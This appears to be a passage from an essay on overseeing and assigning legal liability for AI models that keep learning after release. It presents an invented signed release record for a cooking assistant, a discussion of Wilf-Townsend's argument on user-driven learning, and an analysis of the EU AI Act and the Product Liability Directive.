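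A fuller record for one five-hour lot of the cooking assistant might look like this. All the entries are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Lot | CA-87, 3 December, 15:00 to 20:00 |
| Limits set in advance | Five hours or six million requests |
| Configuration | Hash of the full shared manifest |
| Reference version | Release 12, fully evaluated on 14 November |
| Change since the last lot | Weight update 87, trained on 212,000 ratings; same reward function |
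| Memory | Note-writing software 4.1, unchanged; limit of 50 notes per user |
| Permission | Item 2 of change plan 3, which covers routine retraining |
| Quality compared with the reference | Estimated gain of 0.1 points; at worst a loss of 0.6, with 1 allowed |
| Quality compared with the best version since | Estimated loss of 0.1 points; at worst 0.8, with 1 allowed |
| Allergy test | No failures in 600 questions, so the rate is probably below 0.5% |
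| Not tested | Long conversations; real users' notes |
| Diverted before training | 1,140 duplicate ratings |
| Deviations | Four minutes of filter logs missing; cause found |
| Fallback | Complete configuration of lot CA-86, ready to run |
| Release | Approved by the named quality lead at 14:52 |
| Closure | Requests served, complaints, new notes and incidents; second signature at 21:10 |

The record needs two signatures because someone approves the lot before its answers exist. The first approves a configuration for a limited period, and the second confirms that someone has reviewed what happened during that period.

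A company may be uncomfortable listing what nobody tested, but signing with that list is more honest and helps a deployer decide what to check. A hospital kitchen, for example, might want a much stronger allergy test before relying on this lot, since a failure rate just under 0.5% could still mean about one dangerous answer in every 200.

### When users do the teaching

A signatory can take responsibility for the company's updates, but people outside the company may also change the system. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that this would weaken an assumption behind much AI regulation. Laboratories are sensible targets for regulation today because they understand their models best and largely control what those models can do. If a model learns permanently from its users, some of that control passes to people who know far less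 about the model and cannot test it.

In his main example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its foundation model, and a software company retrains the model as a tool for the insurance industry. An insurance agent then uses the tool over time and unintentionally changes it so that it discriminates illegally against clients.

The agent's use caused the change, but the agent may have had no way to foresee or detect it. The developer has more expertise, but its original model did not discriminate. The software company might be the best candidate to hold responsible because it chose to adapt a general model to an industry with particular legal risks, but it may not have seen the agent's conversations.

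Wilf-Townsend thinks the same shift could undermine laws that cover models based on how much computation was used to train them, because a small model might gain dangerous abilities later. If each user has a different copy, there may be as many models to regulate as there are users. Rules for companies' internal practices, which some experts prefer to rules for individual models, could also miss changes made after release.

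He acknowledges that this is speculative. Learning during use might amount to little more than better memory. How much control users gain also depends on where the learning happens. A developer that hosts every copy can still set limits, run tests and stop updates, but it may not be able to do any of this if copies learn on users' own computers.

### Dividing the liability

Under the AI Act, responsibility for a system can pass from one company to another. The European Commission's *Article 25* explains that a deployer or another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk. The rule suits the case of the software company, which deliberately turned a general model into an insurance product.

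The rule is less suited to the insurance agent, who only used the tool. Treating ordinary use as a modification would give the agent a provider's duties, including technical documentation and risk management, for changes the agent didn't know were happening. CERRE raises a related problem with AI agents that plan and act for themselves. One might start doing high-risk work, such as comparing job candidates, although nobody deployed it for that purpose, and the rule doesn't make clear who is responsible.

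The case for holding developers responsible is strongest when they host the copies and decide how the system learns. They can also test much more cheaply than their customers. Suppose 1,000 insurance agencies use the tool, and learned discrimination causes an average of $400 of harm per agency each year. The developer could run the same set of fictional client files through every copy for $100,000 a year, much less than the total harm of $400,000. If a proper test costs each agency $5,000, no agency has a financial reason to pay for one.

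A small agency might not spot the problem. If the tool's rejection rate for clients from a minority group rises from 10% to 20%, an agency with 20 such clients a year would expect four rejections instead of two, which is too small a difference to distinguish confidently from chance.

If developers had to pay for everything, they might switch off useful learning, monitor customers' conversations more closely, or raise prices for everyone to cover a few careless users. Deployers also control things a developer can't. An agency decides which clients' data to enter, whether to use the tool for a purpose its instructions exclude, and whether a person reviews each rejection. The agency should answer for those decisions, and an intermediary that retrains the model or removes its safeguards should answer for those changes.

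An individual user's liability should depend heavily on intention. Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding someone liable if they deliberately train a model to do something illegal. That may not deter people who are hard to identify or cannot pay damages, so a developer that makes such training easy may need to share the liability. There is little reason to blame a person who accepts suggestions in good faith, because they could neither see nor prevent the resulting change to the model.

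The EU's new Product Liability Directive moves some way in this direction. It is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can still be liable for a defect that appears later if it arises from software or updates within the manufacturer's control. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can itself be liable as a manufacturer. The directive covers injuries and property damage, among other losses, so it could help someone harmed by an almond recipe. It does not cover discrimination alone, so the insurance clients would have to rely on other laws.

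Contracts between the companies can settle who pays whom, but a client who loses coverage has signed none of them. Courts will need evidence of how the tool changed. If the companies have kept the right versions, an investigator can run the same client files through the foundation model, the insurance tool as it was sold, and the agency's copy after a year of use. Discrimination that first appears in the tool as sold would point to the software company's retraining. If it appears only in the agency's copy, the investigator can remove the agency's saved notes and run the files again to see whether the notes or the weights are the cause. This would show where the fault entered, but the court would still have to decide who should have prevented it. A company that controlled the learning but kept no earlier version should not benefit from the missing evidence.
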